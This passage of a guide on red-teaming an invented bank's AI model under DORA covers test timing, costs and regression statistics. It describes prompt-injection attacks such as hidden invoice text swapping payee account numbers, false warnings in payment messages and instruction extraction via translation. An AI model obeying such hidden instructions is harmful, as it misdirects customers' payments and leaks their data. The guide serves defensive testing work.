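Some duties apply anyway under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which adds detail to DORA. As BaFin reads it, a bank must test new systems in proportion to their importance, and analyse and test suppliers' software before using it. Changes normally need an independent review, documented tests and a fallback plan. In its guide, BaFin suggests simulated attacks and AI-specific penetration tests for sufficiently important systems, but it doesn't say that outsiders must carry them out. It also warns that unannounced changes to a supplier's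 model make testing harder.

Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, reads DORA as calling for tests after certain events as well as on fixed dates. Its *DORA* page lists "larger changes, incidents or upgrades" as triggers, so each bank must decide what counts as large.

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024, revised March 2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (not the British AISI), gives more detailed advice on timing. It has no legal force in Europe, but it is useful where DORA is vague. It recommends that the first red teaming in principle take place before release, and that the red team start analysing risks while the system is still being planned. It also lists reasons to repeat the red teaming after release, including new threats, further training of the model, new or altered safeguards, changes to the system prompt, and shifts in the data the system receives.

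When the bank rewords an instruction, a few hours of attacks by staff who didn't write it would be enough, although that list, taken literally, calls for a red team. The Japanese guide says to repeat the work "as necessary" and allows later exercises to concentrate on one threat. It recommends a third party mainly when an organisation lacks enough skilled people of its own.

### March: the launch

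The bank commissions outside red teaming and finishes it before launch because the assistant is new, it reads text from strangers, and the bank has no earlier results to compare it with. Two testers spend two weeks in January attacking a copy of it that contains invented accounts, which leaves about five weeks for repairs and a retest. Two weeks is a modest amount of testing, and FAR.AI spent the same time on ChatGPT agent, a far more capable product.

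The testers try to get another customer's data, to plant false warnings in payment messages, and to make the assistant state wrong fees or deadlines. The Japanese guide recommends including experts in the business, so the testers work with one of the bank's fraud investigators, who knows which lies customers believe. The guide also recommends a contract that covers confidentiality, forbids subcontracting and allows audits of the testers where necessary.

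The test costs €60,000. To see whether it is worth the price, the bank multiplies four estimates:

- a 20% chance that outsiders find a serious flaw that staff missed
- a 10% chance that somebody would otherwise exploit it
- a loss of €5 million if they do
- 80% of that loss avoidable by finding the flaw first

0.20 × 0.10 × €5,000,000 × 0.80 = €80,000

On these figures the test is worth €20,000 more than it costs. It breaks even when the chance of finding a serious flaw is 15%.

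All four numbers are uncertain. If the chance of exploitation is 5% instead of 10%, the value falls to €40,000, which is less than the test costs. The staff are estimating how often they themselves miss serious flaws, so they will probably guess too low. The testing firm's records of how often it found such flaws in comparable products would be a better source, though the firm has a reason to choose flattering cases.

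The average loss can mislead too. Suppose that 95% of successful attacks would cost €2 million and the other 5% would cost €62 million. The average is still €5 million, but the bank might reasonably pay more than the calculated amount to avoid the larger loss. The calculation also leaves out losses that customers bear, which matter even if the bank doesn't have to repay them.

The price also excludes staff time and the cost of a delayed launch. If these add €30,000, the total cost is €90,000, which is more than the loss that testing is expected to prevent. If the testers report on Friday and the bank launches on Monday regardless, the avoidable share of the loss is close to zero.

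Testing firms seldom publish prices for a job of this size, and the estimate by Brundage and colleagues concerns audits of leading AI developers. Quotes from two or three firms would therefore improve the calculation with less effort than a long argument about probabilities. The calculation is most useful for comparing events, and it does not apply to tests that the law requires.

The bank goes ahead with the external red teaming because outsiders are most likely to find something at launch, and because a false warning from its own assistant could cost a customer their savings. It also keeps every attack the testers tried and uses them, along with variations written by staff, as a regression test.

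### May: a minor model update

In May the provider releases a new version of the model, which it says handles dates better. The bank thinks outside testers would have only a 2% chance of finding a serious new flaw. With the other estimates unchanged, an outside test would be worth €8,000, far below its price. The bank runs its regression test instead, which takes a day of staff time. The provider lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while, so the bank finishes the test before switching. If the provider had replaced the model without asking, the bank would have had to run the test as soon as it noticed.

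The regression test has two parts of 500 attacks each. One tests for mild failures, such as the assistant revealing its own instructions, and the other for severe ones, such as giving a false warning or revealing another customer's data.

To save time, a developer first tries 100 of the mild attacks. Two succeed against the old version and five against the new one. The success rate has more than doubled, but the numbers are so small that luck could easily explain the difference. The usual check divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

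z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the old and new versions, p is the success rate for both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attacks on each. If nothing has changed, z will be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. The bank then runs all 500 mild attacks and gets the same two rates, but the larger sample makes the result much clearer.

| Successes, old version | Successes, new version | z | Chance of a gap this large if nothing changed |
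|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.2 | About 25% |
| 10 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 2.6 | About 1% |

A small test is poor evidence that an update is safe. If an update raised the attack success rate from 2% to 5%, a comparison with 100 attacks would detect the increase only about one time in five, and a comparison with 500 attacks about three times in four.

The formula assumes that each attack is an independent attempt, which is rarely true. Suppose the 500 attacks are 25 ideas with 20 wordings each. If one wording works, other wordings of the same idea are more likely to work. With a correlation of 0.2 between wordings of the same idea, the 500 attacks provide only as much information as 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 104, independent ones. The value of z then falls back to about 1.2.

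Running the same attacks on both versions strengthens the comparison, because the bank can look at just the attacks whose result changed. If all ten old successes still work and 15 new ones join them, a test designed for paired results gives a z of 3.9, although the similar wordings weaken that figure too. The bank should therefore read the 15 new successes before it argues about statistics. Thirteen of them use the same idea, asking the assistant to translate its own instructions into another language.

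That is a single, mild new weakness. The bank rewords the instructions and reruns the test, and the number of successes drops to 11. Staff also write 60 new requests of the same type, because a fix can easily work only on the wordings that prompted it. None of the 60 succeeds, and the bank adopts the update without bringing in outside testers.

The severe attacks need a stricter rule. None of the 500 succeeded against either version, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no successes in 500 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

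A 0.6% success rate would still be useful to a criminal. Sending 1,000 one-cent transfers costs €10 plus any bank charges, and at that rate about six of the messages would work. The bound also applies only to attacks like those the bank tried, and more skilled attackers may succeed more often, as they did against Claude in Chrome. The bank therefore blocks an update if even one severe attack succeeds, whatever the value of z.

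### July: a new provider

In July the bank moves to a cheaper model from another company. It commissions five days of outside red teaming and waits for the results before switching. The software that fetches account data stays the same and still prevents the assistant from seeing another customer's account. But only the model's behaviour stops the assistant from repeating a criminal's phone number, and models differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions.

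The testers spend most of their time on payment messages and write new attacks for the new model. Before they start, the bank runs its regression test on both models and saves the full answers. It also keeps its old contract for four weeks after the switch so it can return to the old model.

The contract with the new provider needs as much care as the test. DORA requires the bank to assess the risks, check that the provider is suitable and look for conflicts of interest before signing. If a service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the provider, require the provider to take part in threat-led tests, and include a transition period when the contract ends. The assistant doesn't support a critical function in July, but the bank plans to add payments in October and will probably get better terms if it negotiates them before signing.

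One required clause obliges the provider to report developments that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed level. Agreed levels often measure things like speed and availability, so the clause might not cover a model update that made the assistant easier to trick. The bank should therefore ask for a separate promise of notice before any change to the model, and for the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one.

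Separate tests of the new model and the payment tool make sense here because the new model is cheaper and starts saving the bank money in July. The bank could save on testing by delaying the switch until October and having outsiders test both together, but it would then be harder to tell which one had let an attack succeed, and a fault in either would hold up both.

### October: a payment tool

The October change is the most dangerous of the year. Customers can now upload an invoice and ask the assistant to prepare the payment, which they then approve in the banking app. This gives strangers a second way to put text in front of the model, and for the first time, a mistake by the model can lead to a wrong payment.

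The bank commissions a larger outside test and will not release the tool without it. Three testers work for four weeks in August. At least one specialises in prompt injection and another in conventional attacks on payment software, since CAISI needed both kinds of knowledge to take over ChatGPT agent's session. They concentrate on a few questions:

- Can hidden text in an invoice replace the supplier's account number with a criminal's?
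- Can the approval screen show one payee or amount while the bank pays another?
- Can a payment message left weeks earlier influence a payment the customer makes today?
- Can many small payments get around the daily limit?

Customer approval gives less protection than it seems to. If the assistant copies the wrong account number from an invoice, the customer may see a familiar company name and the correct amount, then approve the payment without checking 20 or more characters. The testers should test this with volunteers who don't know about the trick, because an expert who is looking for it will notice it too easily.

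The August date leaves more than a month for repairs. Microsoft took four or five months to fix EchoLeak, so that may not be enough, and the bank shouldn't announce a release date until it has the test results. Once the bank has fixed the flaws and the testers have retested them, it offers the tool to 1,000 customers with a limit of €50 per payment.

The cost calculation clearly supports this test. If letting the assistant prepare payments triples the chance of exploitation to 30%, and the other estimates stay as they were at launch, the test is worth €240,000. The bank would still break even if the test cost twice as much as the launch test and any one of the estimates were twice the true value.

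Payments are almost certainly a critical function, so the assistant now falls under the yearly testing duty. The bank also has to tell its supervisor in good time that it plans to use the model provider's service for a critical function. DORA requires the bank to rank and fix every problem the tests reveal, and to check that the repairs fully work. The August test can probably count as the first yearly one if the bank has documented it properly. The next is then due by the following August, even if nothing changes in the meantime.

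### November: a leak at another bank

In November, newspapers report that another bank's assistant has leaked customers' transactions. An attacker had hidden instructions in an uploaded document. The bank first checks whether the two assistants share a model, supplier or design. Both read uploaded documents, so the bank can't dismiss the news.

The bank tries the published attack and 50 variations on its test copy the same day, then runs its full regression test. None of the attacks succeeds. The result for the variations is weak evidence on its own, because 50 failed attempts only put an upper bound of about 6% on the success rate. But outside testers spent four weeks in August attacking the assistant through uploaded invoices, and the bank has changed nothing important since then. It adds the new attacks to its regression test and does not commission another outside test.

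The answer would change if one of the attacks worked. The bank would then switch off uploads at once, repair the flaw and have outsiders attack the repair before customers could upload documents again. It should also call in outsiders if the leak came through a component that both banks use and that its own testers never examined.

Newspaper reports may not give enough detail to reproduce the attack. The other bank must report a major incident to its supervisor, but DORA mainly provides for the supervisor to share anonymised information on similar threats with the institution that reported. Other banks are guaranteed only a yearly summary of combined figures. The invented bank should therefore ask its supervisor and its model provider what happened, and repeat the check when it learns more.

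### February: the supervisor's request

In February the supervisor asks how the bank has tested the assistant, and whether the next threat-led test, due the following year, will cover it. The bank answers without a new test, by sending the reports from January, July and August, the regression results, and a list of the flaws with their repair dates. Each record states the exact configuration the testers attacked.

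If compiling the records reveals a change that nobody tested, the bank should test it and tell the supervisor about the gap. Commissioning a new outside test only to make the reply look better would take testers away from work that needs them.

The bank can't use the August results in place of the threat-led test, because DORA requires that test to run on live systems, with a scope that the supervisor has validated. The bank proposes to include the assistant in that scope because it now prepares payments. It also asks for at least one tester who knows how to attack language models, since the testers might otherwise break in through an ordinary server and never try the assistant.

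The model provider has to take part too, and it may worry that attacks on its live service will affect other customers. In such cases, Article 26 allows a pooled test, in which the provider hires an external tester and several financial institutions take part, with one of them directing it. This would suit a model that many banks use, but it might reveal little about any one bank's instructions and payment tool, so the bank should have those tested as well.

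At the end of the threat-led test, the authority confirms in writing that the bank carried it out according to the rules. This confirmation does not mean the assistant is secure.

### The year's decisions

| Event | Decision | Scope | Must it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: launch | Outside red teaming, two weeks | The whole assistant, especially payment messages and other customers' data | Yes, with time for repairs |
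| May: minor model update | Regression test | 500 mild and 500 severe attacks on both versions; outsiders only if a severe attack works or a rise has no clear explanation | Yes, if the provider allows it; otherwise as soon as the bank notices the change |
| July: new provider | Outside red teaming, five days, plus a regression test | New attacks on the new model, mostly through payment messages | Yes, while the old model is still available |
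| October: payment tool | Outside red teaming, four weeks | Invoices, approval screen, payment limits and the payment software | Yes, followed by a small release with low limits |
| November: leak at a similar bank | Regression test with the new attack added | Uploaded documents; outsiders if the attack works or a shared component is untested | No release is waiting, but the bank starts the same day |
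| February: supervisor's request | No new test for the reply | Existing records; the assistant joins the next threat-led test | No, because the assistant is already live |
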